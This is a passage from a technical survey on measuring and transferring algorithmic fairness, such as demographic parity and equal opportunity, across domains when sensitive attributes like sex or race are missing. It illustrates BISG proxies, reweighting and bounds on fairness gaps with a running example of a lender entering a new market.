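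On Adult, discarding uncertain people made almost no difference. On COMPAS it saved four points of accuracy and narrowed the equal opportunity gap, but the demographic parity gap was wider than with all predictions. The weighted version did better than using all predictions on every COMPAS measure in the table. (The same experiments included a reimplementation of FairDA, which left parity gaps of 8.7 points on Adult and 22.9 on COMPAS.)

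Kenfack and colleagues argue that a model can hardly discriminate against people whose group is difficult to infer. Results on their five datasets partly support this. In the law school data, the attribute predictor was only 55% accurate, and a classifier trained without fairness constraints had a parity gap of 1.4 points. On Adult, the predictor was 85% accurate and the gap was 18 points. But the largest gap, 28 points, was on COMPAS, where the predictor was 72% accurate.

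In the x₁ and x₂ example, if the lender keeps only people whose sex it can predict with 90% confidence, it keeps those with both features or neither. The classifier approves every predicted woman in this group and refuses every predicted man, so the lender would notice the unfairness it missed when it used the full set of labels. But a different classifier that approves only people with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 would approve nobody in this group, so its measured gap would be zero even though it approves 30% of all women and 20% of all men.

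These experiments also used the easiest kind of transfer, because the 20% of records with attributes and the 80% without came from the same dataset and had the same distribution. In a new market, the predictor can make wrong predictions with high confidence, as in the earlier example where the share of women fell, and a confidence threshold does not filter these out. The lender also needs a few records with X, Y and A together to choose the threshold and check the result.

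### Correcting weak predictions

Zhu and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They keep everyone, use predictors that may be little better than chance, and correct for the errors. They prefer weak predictors because these reveal less about any individual.

Measuring fairness with uncorrected predictions of a sensitive attribute can give misleading results. On COMPAS, with race predicted from surnames, some models had a measured gap of about 2 points when the true gap was over 10. The predictions also made random forests look fairer than decision trees, when the reverse was true. If prediction errors are unrelated to the classifier's decisions, the estimate understates the true gap by a fixed proportion, so the error is largest when the classifier is most unfair.

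To make the correction, the lender first estimates the predictor's error rates from the agreement among three predictors, as described earlier. It does this separately for approved and refused applicants, then works backwards from the predicted counts to the true ones. In the x₁ and x₂ example, the predictor labels 250 of the 500 approved applicants as women. It gives that label to 69.2% of approved women and 14.3% of approved men. If W is the number of approved women:

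250 = 0.692 × W + 0.143 × (500 − W)

This gives W = 325, the correct answer, although the labels alone showed no gap. But if the lender uses the predictor's overall rates, 75% and 25%, the equation gives W = 250 and the gap disappears again. The lender needs separate error rates for approved and refused applicants because the predictor's error rates differ between them.

Zhu and colleagues tested both versions on COMPAS, with seven models to audit and three race predictors that were 69% accurate on average. Uncorrected estimates of the demographic parity gap were wrong by 41% to 51% of its true size. Correcting them with the predictor's overall error rates reduced this to between 11% and 31%. Correcting with separate error rates for each decision left errors of 15% to 45%, and for two of the models the results were slightly worse than with no correction. So the version that worked best assumes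 the predictor's errors are unrelated to the decisions, which is the assumption the theory was meant to avoid.

The correction also needs predictors to be better than chance for both approved and refused people and to make independent errors. The COMPAS predictors all used names, so they may well have made the same mistakes. In a test on the CelebA celebrity photographs, the researchers added random errors to a gender predictor and simulated the other two predictors, which made these conditions easier to meet. When accuracy was reduced to 58%, uncorrected estimates were wrong by 78% of the true gap, compared with 20% after correction with separate rates and 9% with overall rates.

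The correction can also be used during training. A smile classifier trained on CelebA to have no demographic parity gap on the noisy labels had a true gap of 5.8 points. Constraining the corrected gap instead left a true gap of between 1.5 and 4.5 points, depending on which image features were used to simulate the extra predictors. Training with true attributes left a gap of 2.1 points.

For our lender, the choice between FairDSR and the correction depends on how well its features predict the sensitive attribute. On a dataset like the Taiwanese credit data, very few applicants would pass a strict confidence threshold, so FairDSR would have little to train on. The lender could still apply the correction, but with such a weak predictor it would greatly magnify any error in the measured gap.

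### Whether error rates carry over from the source

A lender without three independent predictors might measure its sex predictor's error rates in the old market, where it knows everyone's sex. This is valid under attribute shift because both models are fixed functions of X, so the predictor labels the same share of women as women in both markets, overall and among approved and refused women separately. But the lender doesn't need these error rates for demographic parity, since under attribute shift it can measure the gap directly on its old customers, as explained earlier.

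Under covariate shift, the rates change, as they would in the earlier one-feature example. A correction that uses the old rates would then add error to an estimate that was accurate when computed by averaging probabilities.

Race prediction in the United States provides real evidence of how much error rates can vary from place to place.

### BISG and race data from the census

US lenders generally may not ask applicants for credit cards or car loans about their race. To look for discrimination, lenders and regulators often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates race from a person's surname and address. The census is the source domain, since it records race, and the lender's customers are the target. For a person with surname s in area g, the probability of belonging to racial group r is:

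P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / [the same product summed over all groups]

Suppose a person has a surname whose bearers are 40% Black and 60% white, and lives in a neighbourhood that contains 0.03% of the country's Black population and 0.01% of its white population. Multiplying each surname share by the matching neighbourhood share gives 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.012 for Black and 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 for white. The address therefore raises the probability that the person is Black from 40% to 0.012 / (0.012 + 0.006) ≈ 67%.

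Health researchers developed BISG in 2008 and 2009. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau later used it in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans to minority borrowers. The formula assumes that surname and location are independent within each racial group, which is false where relatives with the same surname live near each other. The lender must also assume that, among people with a given surname and address, borrowers have the same racial mix as everyone else.

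Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested a version of BISG that also uses first names. They matched 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, who report their race when they register, with average car insurance premiums for their ZIP code, age and sex. The method labelled 81% of all voters correctly, including 91% of white voters but only 65% of Black voters. It labelled 32% of Black voters as white.

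A typical audit regresses price on race and measures the difference between groups. With self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. Xin and colleagues show that, with predicted race, each group's coefficient is a weighted average across the true groups in it. The predicted Black group was 74% Black and 22% white, and the predicted white group was 11% Black. If race labels had no other connection with price, this mixing would shrink the measured difference to $1.71.

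The actual regression on predicted race gave a difference of $3.42, larger than the true one. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment, the estimate was $2.27 with predicted race and $1.74 with reported race. The method probably overestimates the difference because it tends to assign people to whichever group is common in their area. It is more likely to mislabel white residents of mostly Black areas, who pay those areas' higher premiums, and Black residents of mostly white areas, who pay less.

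This effect was easy to find in the data because the premiums depended only on postal code, age and sex, and the race predictor also used postal code. Real insurers set prices by area too, so the problem is not artificial, but its size may differ when prices also reflect each driver's record.

The researchers then compared 100 postal codes and found that the method's overcount of Black voters rose by about 22 for every 100 Black voters a postal code had beyond the number implied by statewide proportions. (The printed definition subtracts predicted from actual counts, but the reported averages match only predicted minus actual.) A lender that measured BISG's error rates in one region would therefore have the wrong rates for a region with a different racial mix.

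### Finding the range of possible gaps

A lender that cannot trust a single estimate of the gap can calculate every value that its data allow. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, consider two datasets that share some proxy variables, such as surname and address. One also contains the lender's decisions, and the other also contains the sensitive attribute. Because nothing links individuals in the two datasets, the gap usually has a range of possible values.

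For people with the same proxy value, let p be the share who are women and q the share the lender approves. The share who are both women and approved must lie between two limits:

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ share who are approved women ≤ min(p, q)

Suppose there are 100 applicants with each of two proxy values, and the lender approves 60 people with the first value and 30 with the second. The range depends on how well the proxy separates women from men:

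| | Strong proxy | Weak proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Women with the first value | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Women with the second value | 10 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Possible number of approved women, out of 100 | 50 to 70 | 20 to 90 |
| Possible number of approved men, out of 100 | 40 to 20 | 70 to 0 |
| Women's approval rate minus men's | 10 to 50 points | −50 to 90 points |
| Estimate from averaged probabilities | 24 points | 6 points |

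The lender can tell from the strong proxy that it approves women more often than men, but not by how much. It learns almost nothing from the weak proxy, and the single estimate of 6 points looks more precise than it is. The estimate relies on the assumption that approval is unrelated to sex among people with the same proxy value, which is what an audit for discrimination is supposed to check.

Better proxies and additional assumptions narrow these ranges, as Kallus and colleagues found in case studies of mortgage decisions and doses of warfarin, a blood-thinning drug. More records would not narrow them, because the ranges do not come from sampling error.

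The range for demographic parity shrinks to a single value when the source contains every feature that the credit model uses and the model gives everyone with the same features the same decision, because q is then either 0 or 1. This is why averaged probabilities gave the right answer in the x₁ and x₂ example. The census has none of these features, only names and addresses, so a lender that relies on it gets a range. The equal opportunity gap usually has a range even when the source contains all the features, because people with the same features do not all repay.

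The main results assume that both datasets come from the same population, but Kallus and colleagues note that the datasets only need to have the same P(A | Z), the distribution of the sensitive attribute given the proxies. This is the covariate shift assumption, applied to the proxies. If it fails, the true gap can lie outside the calculated range without the lender knowing.

*Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) uses a related method, which builds many complete populations that fit the two datasets and calculates the gap in each. A bank might know its customers' savings and occupation, while a census records occupation and ethnicity. With three yes-or-no variables, only two numbers remain unknown, so the researchers tried 100 values of each.

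In 25,000 simulated audits, the range of possible gaps always contained the true demographic parity gap, but its average width was 57 points. The average of the possible gaps was almost exactly right across all the audits, but it was typically off by around 15 points in a single audit. Most of the simulations made the two datasets disagree on how common each value of the shared variable was, so they give little evidence about what happens when that variable relates to ethnicity differently in the two populations.

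Even a wide range can sometimes be enough to tell whether a disparity crosses a threshold. US employment guidance treats a group's rate of favourable outcomes as a possible sign of discrimination if it is less than 80% of another group's. In a test on the Adult dataset, the ratio was below 80% in every population that fitted the data.

In another 2025 paper with the same main title, Ramineni and colleagues instead build a single synthetic dataset using assumptions such as that ethnicity is unrelated to savings among people with the same occupation. On COMPAS, the best version reproduced the ratio of the two racial groups' favourable outcomes almost exactly. The results on Adult were also close, but the shared variables included "relationship", whose values "husband" and "wife" indicate sex. A lender whose datasets share only occupation should not expect the same accuracy. Both halves of each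 dataset described the same population, so the tests did not involve transfer between populations.

### Asking a small sample

The remaining option is to learn the true attribute of some people in the target. If the lender asks a random sample, it needs no assumptions about the old market, but small samples give imprecise estimates. With approval rates near 50%, it would need replies from about 770 women and 770 men to measure the demographic parity gap to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence.

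Awasthi and colleagues reduce the number of questions with active sampling, which means choosing whom to ask. Their algorithm, for the equal opportunity gap, works as follows:

1. Ask a random sample of people whose true outcome is positive, and use the answers to estimate the group proportions.
2. Draw another batch of such people, and ask those whose predicted probability is closest to 50%.
3. Use all the answers so far to estimate the attribute predictor's error rates, both overall and among people with positive predictions.
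4. Repeat the second and third steps until the error rates stop changing, then use them to correct the estimated gap.

The final formula uses error rates among people with positive predictions, so it does not require errors to be unrelated to decisions. However, the printed algorithm estimates those rates mainly from the hardest cases, where the predictor makes more mistakes than usual. In their experiment on Adult, the researchers took the safer approach of using true attributes for the people they had asked and predicted attributes for everyone else. With this approach, asking people whose attributes were uncertain gave an accurate estimate with significantly fewer answers than asking people at random. Estimates from the sampled people alone were much less reliable.

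The same approach helps in the x₁ and x₂ example. If the lender asks the 500 people whose sex it can predict with only 60% confidence, and uses its predictions for the rest, it estimates that it approves 70% of women and 30% of men. This 40-point gap is much closer to the true gap of 30 points than the original estimate of zero. The remaining error comes from 50 people whom active sampling never selects because the predictor was confident about their sex, but wrong.

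A new market could have many more such people, because the predictor's confidence scores are based on the old one. Awasthi and colleagues offer no guarantee for their algorithm and tested it without a shift between domains. The lender should therefore reserve some of its questions for randomly chosen applicants, including those whose sex seems obvious. If the predictor is wrong about many of them, its confidence scores are no use for deciding whom to ask or whom to leave out of training.

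## Carrying over the fairness constraint without predicting individuals' attributes

FairDA and WFC depend on guesses about each new applicant's sex. The lender can avoid guessing by enforcing fairness on its old customers' data instead, but the classifier must then remain fair when applied to new applicants.

### PCCS step by step

Coston and colleagues impose fairness by changing how much each old record counts in training. Suppose the lender has 300 old customers and knows one feature, whether a person is salaried or self-employed:

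| Old customers | Salaried | Self-employed |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 20, of whom 18 repaid | 80, of whom 48 repaid |
| Men | 160, of whom 144 repaid | 40, of whom 24 repaid |

In this invented example, 60% of old customers are salaried, compared with 30% of new applicants. PCCS then works as follows:

1. Weight each old customer by how much more common their features are in the new market. Salaried people get 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5 and self-employed people get 0.7 / 0.4 = 1.75. With many features, Coston and colleagues estimate these ratios from a logistic regression that learns to tell the two markets apart.
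2. Add up the weights by group. Women have a total of 20 × 0.5 + 80 × 1.75 = 150, and men also have 150. The weighted repayment rates are 62% for women and 76% for men, a difference of 14 points.
3. Choose new weights that bring the difference down to δ or less. Among all the sets of weights that do this, take the one closest to the weights from step 1.
4. Train the credit model on the old records with the new weights, and apply it to the new applicants.

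In symbols, step 3 is:

minimise Σ |wᵢ − w_CS(xᵢ)|

Here w_CS(xᵢ) is person i's weight from step 1. No weight can be negative, and each group's total weight must stay the same. Fixing the totals keeps the denominators of the repayment rates constant, which makes the constraint linear and the problem easy to solve.

If δ is 4 points, the lender has to move 15 units of weight between people who repaid and people who did not. It could move 7.5 from women who defaulted to women who repaid, and 7.5 from men who repaid to men who defaulted. The weighted repayment rates would then be 67% for women and 71% for men.

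### Equal repayment rates do not guarantee equal scores

PCCS equalises average outcomes across groups in the training data, while the lender wants the model's average scores to be equal across groups. Coston and colleagues argue that equal outcomes encourage equal scores if the average score is close to the average outcome. The two averages have to be close within each group, however, and a model that does not know anyone's sex may not achieve that, because it has to give self-employed women and self-employed men the same score.

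The example shows how much this can matter. With the weights from step 1, the model gives salaried people a score of 90% and self-employed people 60%, and the average scores of women and men differ by 14 points. If the lender then changes only the weights of self-employed women and salaried men, the scores become 81.7% and 63.6%, and the difference in average scores falls to 8.4 points. If it instead scales each person's weight by a factor that depends only on their sex and whether they repaid, the difference falls only to 12.5 points.

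Both choices bring the repayment rates to within 4 points and are equally close to the original weights, so the formula doesn't determine which to use. Coston and colleagues note that the lender can use other measures of distance. Squared distance would give a unique answer but would still constrain outcomes rather than scores.

### What PCCS achieved in two tests

Coston and colleagues first used the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, a US survey of healthcare spending. The source domain was people with incomes below $21,000, and the target domain was everyone else. The model predicted whether a person's annual spending was above the national median of $1,272. The groups were Black and white women and men.

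The other test used data modelled on the East African mobile lender's. The source and target were two countries, and the groups were women and men above and below 35. The lender approves a loan when the predicted chance of repayment is above 75%.

The table gives two results for the target. The first is AUC, which measures how well the model ranks people by outcome. The second is the largest difference between any two groups, in percentage points, in the share of people whose score passes the threshold.

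| Method | Medical AUC | Medical difference | Loans AUC | Loans difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on the source, no changes | 0.799 | 30.2 | 0.642 | 8.1 |
| Weights from step 1 only | 0.786 | 21.1 | 0.639 | 7.2 |
| Fairness correction in the source only | 0.799 | 18.5 | 0.640 | 7.7 |
| PCCS, δ = 5 points | 0.788 | 14.3 | 0.630 | 3.3 |
| Train on the target's own outcomes | 0.800 | 27.7 | 0.658 | 14.5 |

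PCCS more than halved the difference in both tests and reduced AUC by only 0.011 or 0.012. On the medical data, weighting alone produced more than half of the improvement, although it is not designed to improve fairness. A fairness correction made without accounting for the target domain did slightly better than weighting and did not reduce AUC. On the loan data, neither method helped much alone, and PCCS was clearly better than both.

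These results are encouraging for our lender, but the loan test has weaknesses. The model was not very accurate, and the 75% threshold is strict. If few people in any group met the threshold, the differences between groups would be small for that reason alone. Coston and colleagues do not report approval rates or margins of error.

The setting δ also gave only loose control. On the medical data, the differences in scores fluctuated as δ changed, with a slight downward trend as δ approached zero. This would be expected if the constraint applies to outcomes and affects scores indirectly. On the loan data, δ values of 8 points or more had no effect because the weights from step 1 already satisfied the constraint at those values.

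Knowing the target's attributes can help much more. Coston and colleagues also propose target-fair covariate shift, which uses sensitive attributes from the target and none from the source. It cut the medical difference to 3.4 points, though AUC fell to 0.708. On the loan data, the difference was 4.4 points, slightly more than with PCCS. With no attributes in either domain, weighting seems to help little. *Fair Classification under Covariate Shift and Missing Protected Attribute* combined covariate shift weights with proxies chosen by experts, which worked little better than deleting the proxies.

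### The price of weighting

Weighting lowered AUC slightly in both tests, even though matching the new market should make a model more accurate there. One likely reason is that weights make some records count much more than others, so the model effectively learns from fewer people. Rezaei, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift*, warn that this makes weighting fragile.

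Suppose a feature follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both markets, but the two averages are d standard deviations apart. The variance of the weights is then exp(d²) − 1, and 1,000 weighted records are worth about 1,000 / exp(d²) ordinary ones. That is 368 records if the averages are one standard deviation apart, and 18 if they are two apart. (Rezaei and colleagues state that a condition for bounded error fails in this case even when the averages differ only slightly. The quantity in their condition is exp(d²), which is finite but grows very quickly.)

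### Why parity among old customers may not carry over

The weights in step 1 depend on features but not on sex. They make the old customers as a whole resemble the new applicants, but they cannot change the share of women among people with the same features. After weighting, the old market's women therefore resemble the new market's women only if that share, P(A | X), is the same in both markets.

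PCCS therefore requires covariate shift to hold for both repayment and sex. Coston and colleagues state the assumption for repayment, and WFC also makes the assumption for sex.

The model with scores of 81.7% and 63.6% can produce a gap between women's and men's average scores that the lender can't detect. Suppose half of new applicants are women, and 30% of all applicants are salaried. If women and men are equally likely to be salaried, their average scores are identical. If every salaried applicant is a man, the averages differ by 10.9 points, but the lender's records are the same as in the first case.

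The same assumption affects the group totals that PCCS holds fixed. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, where women fell from half of the old market to a fifth of the new one, the weights would give women 39% of the total instead of 20%. Although PCCS never labels individuals, its error in group proportions is the same as the error from averaging an attribute predictor's probabilities.

### Bounding the gap in the new market

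Schumann and colleagues ask how much larger a gap can become when a model moves. Their first theorem concerns the false positive rate, which for the lender is the approval rate among people who would not repay. Leaving out the term for sampling error, it is:

target gap ≤ source gap + ½ d_women + ½ d_men + λ

The distance d_women measures how much the features of women who would not repay differ between the old market and the new one, and d_men does the same for men. Both range from 0 to 2, as in the earlier bound on prediction error.

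A fixed model's false positive rate among women can change between domains only if the features of women who would not repay change, and ½d_women limits how much the rate can change. The same holds for men. At worst, the two rates move apart and the gap grows by the sum of their changes. The λ term can be zero here, because a model that refuses everyone makes no mistakes about people who would not repay.

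For example, if the source gap is 2 points, d_women is 0.2 and d_men is 0.1, the target gap is at most 2 + 10 + 5 = 17 points. To cover false negative rates as well, the lender also needs the distances for people who would repay, which brings the total to four comparisons. A single model must then be accurate in all four cells, so λ is no longer trivially zero.

Comparing the markets as a whole can miss a large difference within one group, which these separate distances reveal. Suppose women are 10% of the people who would not repay. If the women's distributions in the two markets don't overlap and the men's are identical, the overall distance is only 0.2, but d_women is 2. Ordinary domain alignment could therefore leave the smaller group badly matched.

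Schumann and colleagues demonstrate the worst case with artificial data. They train a model on a source with 900 people from a majority and 100 from a minority. In the target, the minority's positive and negative cases swap places. The false positive rate is then close to 0% for the majority and close to 100% for the minority.

The lender cannot calculate d_women or d_men because it does not know which new applicants are women or which would repay. So although the theorem explains when fairness transfers, the lender cannot use it to check whether fairness has transferred.

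### Training with a few attributes from the target

The bound leads to a training method with three goals. The model learns to predict the outcome in both domains. A "fairness head" makes its representation of people with negative outcomes in the source uninformative about group membership. A "transfer head" makes source and target people with negative outcomes look alike, separately within each group. As a formula, the loss is:

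L_Y + λ_Fair × L_A + λ_DA × (L_d,women + L_d,men)

L_A and the two L_d terms are adversarial losses like those in FairDA. In their experiments, Schumann and colleagues replace them with a more stable penalty on differences between the distributions of the model's predictions. They also use one transfer head and training samples with equal numbers from each group.

For each group, the experiments used 1,000 source examples and 50 to 1,000 target examples, all with known attributes. "Source" and "target" here were different attributes within one dataset. In some experiments the model learned to be fair between women and men and then had to be fair between white and non-white people, and in others the order was reversed. The table gives the smallest gap in false positive rates that each approach achieved, in percentage points.

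| Transfer | Target examples per group | Source head only | Target head only | Both heads | Both heads and transfer head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, race to sex | 50 | 6.1 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Census, race to sex | 1,000 | 6.1 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Census, sex to race | 100 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Census, sex to race | 1,000 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| COMPAS, race to sex | 50 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
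| COMPAS, sex to race | 50 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The transfer head gave the smallest gap in 13 of the 16 settings. The three exceptions, all shown in the table, come from the census data. Two of them had 1,000 target examples per group, and with that many the model can learn fairness directly from the target. That does not explain the third, which had 100. The results are also noisy. In one transfer, the target head alone did worse with 500 examples than with 50.

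The method looks promising for a lender that can survey 50 women and 50 men in the new market. But the gaps in the table are the best found across different weights on the heads, and 100 people would be too few to choose those weights reliably. The experiments also provide little evidence about moving between countries, since both "domains" came from the same population.

Other methods with similar aims also need target attributes. Rezaei and colleagues train a model against the worst plausible set of target outcomes and add a fairness penalty calculated from each target person's group. *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (An, Ding and colleagues, 2022) describes training a model to give the same answer when an input changes in ways that should not matter, and to do this equally well for every group. Both methods can work without the target's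 outcomes, but neither suits a lender that does not record sex.

### Which fairness measures survive which shifts

Sometimes the lender needs no special method, because the fairness measure it cares about does not change. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* considers the case where repayment rates change, possibly by different amounts in different groups, while P(X | Y, A) stays the same. For example, the proportion of women who repay may change, but the distribution of features stays the same among women who repay and among women who default.

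Any fixed rule based on features then approves the same share of creditworthy women in both markets. The same is true of creditworthy men, so the equal opportunity gap cannot change. The false positive rates stay the same too.

Demographic parity behaves differently because the overall approval rate mixes the two kinds of applicant:

approval rate = r × TPR + (1 − r) × FPR

Here r is the group's repayment rate, and TPR and FPR are the credit model's true and false positive rates for that group. In the original table of 300 applicants, these rates were 60% and 10% for women, and 80% and 20% for men. The repayment rates were 80% and 70%. Now suppose women's repayment rate falls to 60% and nothing else changes:

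| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Women's approval rate | 50% | 40% |
| Men's approval rate | 62% | 62% |
| Demographic parity gap | 12 points | 22 points |
| Equal opportunity gap | 20 points | 20 points |

The paper proves that a useful classifier can satisfy demographic parity both before and after such a change only if the two groups' repayment rates move in one particular ratio. With the approval rates above, women's repayment rate would have to move by 12 points for every 10-point move in men's, which would happen only by coincidence.

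As the shift grew in the paper's simulations, the gap in error rates stayed near 3 points, while the demographic parity gap rose from almost zero to more than 20 points. The results confirm the algebra, but the researchers built the data to satisfy the assumption, so the results are not evidence that real markets satisfy it.

The paper also offers a correction that restores demographic parity by setting a new threshold for each group, but this requires knowing the sensitive attribute of everyone in the target domain. In one simulation, the correction cut the parity gap from 10.6 points to 2.0, but the gap in error rates rose from 2.9 points to about 15.

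The lender may still be able to estimate the new parity gap without knowing the new applicants' sex. Its old records show the features of four groups: women and men who repaid, and women and men who did not. If the assumption holds, the new applicants are a mix of the same four groups. The lender could look for the proportions that best reproduce the new applicants' features, as it did earlier with two groups. The estimate would be unreliable if the four groups have similar features. The paper leaves the case of missing attributes for future work.

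We can now compare the main assumptions. The table assumes that the lender uses one fixed rule based on X.

| What stays the same | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Features within each group, P(X \| A) | Stays the same | Can change |
| Features within each group and outcome, P(X \| Y, A) | Can change | Stays the same |
| Repayment given features and group, P(Y \| X, A) | Can change | Can change |

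A lender that wants equal opportunity and believes the assumption in the middle row holds could train its model to have equal true positive rates across groups of old customers, with one threshold for everyone. It could then use the model unchanged on new customers.

That belief is easier to defend for one country over time than across two countries. In a recession, the people who repay may look much as they did before, even though there are fewer of them. In a new country, women who repay may have different incomes and use their phones differently. The assumption also generally conflicts with the one behind PCCS, because P(Y | X) has to change if repayment rates change while the features of people who repay and people who default stay the same.

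### How quickly a gap can grow

When no measure is certain to survive, the lender can still ask how bad the change could be. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, prove upper limits for two kinds of shift. For a change in features, the demographic parity gap satisfies:

target gap ≤ source gap + Σ over groups of √(β(1 − β) × V)

β is the group's approval rate in the source. V is the variance of the weights that would turn the group's old feature distribution into its new one. The change in a group's approval rate equals the covariance between those weights and the lender's decisions, and a covariance can never exceed the product of the two standard deviations.

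Suppose the lender approves 50% of women and 62% of men in the old market, and one normally distributed feature shifts by a fifth of a standard deviation in each group. V is then about 0.04, and the limit is 12 + 10 + 10 = 32 points. In the worst case, this small shift could nearly triple the gap. Approval rates near 50% allow the largest changes.

The formula treats each group separately, so the limit also covers a shift that affects only women. *Fairness under Covariate Shift* (2023) tests methods on data with this kind of "asymmetric" shift. The lender cannot measure V for either group without sensitive attributes in the target data, so it has to assume a maximum value for V.

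For a change in repayment rates with P(X | Y, A) fixed, Chen and colleagues give:

target gap ≤ source gap + Σ over groups of B × |TPR − FPR|

B is the largest change in the group's repayment rate. If each rate can move by up to 10 points, the original gap of 12 points can grow to at most 12 + 5 + 6 = 23, which happens when women's rate falls by 10 points and men's rises by 10. If both fall by 10 points, the gap shrinks to 11. The formula also implies a drawback of accuracy, because a model's parity gap can change more the better the model separates people who repay from people who do not.

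This limit may be more practical for the lender because outside statistics could help it choose B. A credit bureau or survey might report default rates for women and men in the new country even if no individual record includes sex.

Chen and colleagues tested both limits on about 1.6 million US census records from 2014 to 2018, using models that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. When they moved a model from 2014 to 2018 within a state, the income label, which corresponds to repayment in our example, shifted more than the features did. The second limit was higher than the actual change in the parity gap, as it should be, but by less than a factor of ten. When they moved models between states, which is closer to our lender's situation, the features shifted more, and the first limit was useful only for some approval thresholds.

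### Sharing a model between tasks

In the work discussed so far, the source and target share the same prediction task. Aguirre and Dredze (2023), in *Transferring Fairness using Multi-Task Learning with Limited Demographic Information*, ask whether fairness can transfer between different tasks, such as from detecting hate speech to judging the sentiment of tweets. Both tasks have outcome labels, but only one has demographic labels.

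They train one model on both tasks at once. A shared language model turns each text into numbers, and each task has its own final layer. The loss is:

L_target task + L_source task + λ × ε(source task)

The last term is a fairness penalty, which the researchers can calculate only for the source task. It can affect the target task only by changing the language model that both tasks share.

The measure ε compares how often people from different groups who have the same true outcome get each prediction. It is the logarithm of the largest ratio between any two groups' rates, so 0 is perfectly fair. In the original table of applicants, the lender refuses 40% of creditworthy women and 20% of creditworthy men, a ratio of 2. The false positive rates have the same ratio, and no other ratio is larger, so ε is log 2, or 0.69.

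The table gives ε for four target tasks. Two are clinical and use the same hospital's records, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The other two use social media posts, with race as the attribute.

| Training | Hospital deaths | Medical conditions | Hate speech | Tweet sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target task alone | 0.25 | 0.28 | 1.58 | 0.33 |
| Target task alone, with its own demographic labels | 0.22 | 0.26 | 1.63 | 0.28 |
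| Both tasks, no fairness penalty | 0.17 | 0.27 | 1.45 | 0.37 |
| Both tasks, penalty on the source task | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.80 | 0.28 |

With the penalty on the source task, the model was fairer than an ordinary single-task model in all four cases, with similar accuracy. On three tasks it was even fairer than a model that used the target's own demographic labels. But for hospital deaths, training on both tasks without a fairness penalty gave a better result, so the penalty did not cause the improvement there.

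The method can also combine attributes. In online reviews, Aguirre and Dredze applied a penalty for one attribute (age or gender) to one task and a penalty for the other to a second task. For sentiment, ε across the four combinations of age and gender fell from 0.95 to 0.58. A model trained on sentiment alone with both attributes had an ε of 0.77.

It is less clear what the model carries from one task to the other. When Aguirre and Dredze paired tweet sentiment with other source tasks, ε was 0.28 with hate speech, from the same domain, but 0.23 with online reviews and 0.25 with hospital deaths. A penalty on gender in hospital notes therefore did slightly more for racial fairness on Twitter than a penalty on race in other social media posts. It is hard to see how information about the groups could explain this. Aguirre and Dredze suggest that the penalty partly works as a regulariser, discouraging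 the model from fitting its training data too closely. If that is the main effect, the lender might get a similar benefit without any demographic data. These comparisons do not rule that out because none of them omits the penalty.

The transfer did not always work. Pairing tweet sentiment with predicting medical conditions gave 0.32, almost the same as no intervention. The model predicted medical conditions poorly in that pairing, which may be why the penalty had little effect. The benefit also disappeared when the researchers trained on one task after the other rather than both together, so a lender could not simply take a model that someone else had made fair and adapt it to its own loans.

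Another problem, which Aguirre and Dredze acknowledge, is that they used the target's demographic labels to choose among trained models. They kept models with at least 95% of the ordinary model's performance on validation data and picked the fairest. The lender could instead choose the model that was fairest on the source task, but Aguirre and Dredze warn that this may miss the best one, especially if the two tasks involve different populations.

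## How well the methods work, and where transfer breaks down

FairDA narrowed both fairness gaps in all six experiments, but in four of them it removed only about a fifth of the demographic parity gap. For each experiment, Liang and colleagues split one public dataset into a source and a target domain. They kept a quarter of the target data for testing, used the true sensitive attributes in that portion to measure the gaps, and ran each method five times.

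In each of the last three columns of the table, the first number is for an ordinary classifier trained on the target with no fairness term, and the second is for FairDA. Accuracy is in per cent and gaps are in percentage points.

| Dataset and attribute | Source → target (records) | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, sex | Under 24 (881) → 24 and over (4,397) | 67.7 → 66.1 | 12.8 → 5.0 | 13.7 → 4.2 |
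| COMPAS, race | Under 24 (881) → 24 and over (4,397) | 67.5 → 61.1 | 14.1 → 8.5 | 14.3 → 9.6 |
| Adult, sex | Other work (11,915) → private sector (33,307) | 85.7 → 84.5 | 10.0 → 8.0 | 9.9 → 7.3 |
| Adult, sex | US (41,292) → other countries (3,930) | 83.9 → 82.5 | 10.7 → 8.5 | 9.3 → 7.0 |
| Toxicity (online comments), race | Split by date (11,010 → 7,340) | 76.1 → 73.9 | 10.8 → 8.5 | 11.8 → 6.9 |
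| CelebA, sex | Split by whether the face looks young (121,560 → 81,040) | 86.4 → 86.3 | 13.2 → 10.4 | 23.7 → 18.9 |

Liang and colleagues also ran three methods that use no source data: the adversarial reweighting method described earlier; KSMOTE, which forms artificial groups and promotes fairness between them; and FairRF, which relies on features that correlate with the missing attribute. They write that FairDA consistently beat these methods, but there are two exceptions. On Adult split by work class, KSMOTE had a parity gap of 7.2 points against FairDA's 8.0, although KSMOTE's equal opportunity gap was 13.8, worse than the ordinary classifier's. On Adult split by country, FairRF's equal opportunity gap was 6.8 points against FairDA's 7.0, a difference too small to matter.

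FairRF is a more serious competitor to FairDA. In both Adult experiments, its parity gap was within 0.3 points of FairDA's, and it was slightly more accurate. On data like these, a lender whose staff can name a few good proxies for the sensitive attribute might gain little from using its old market's records.

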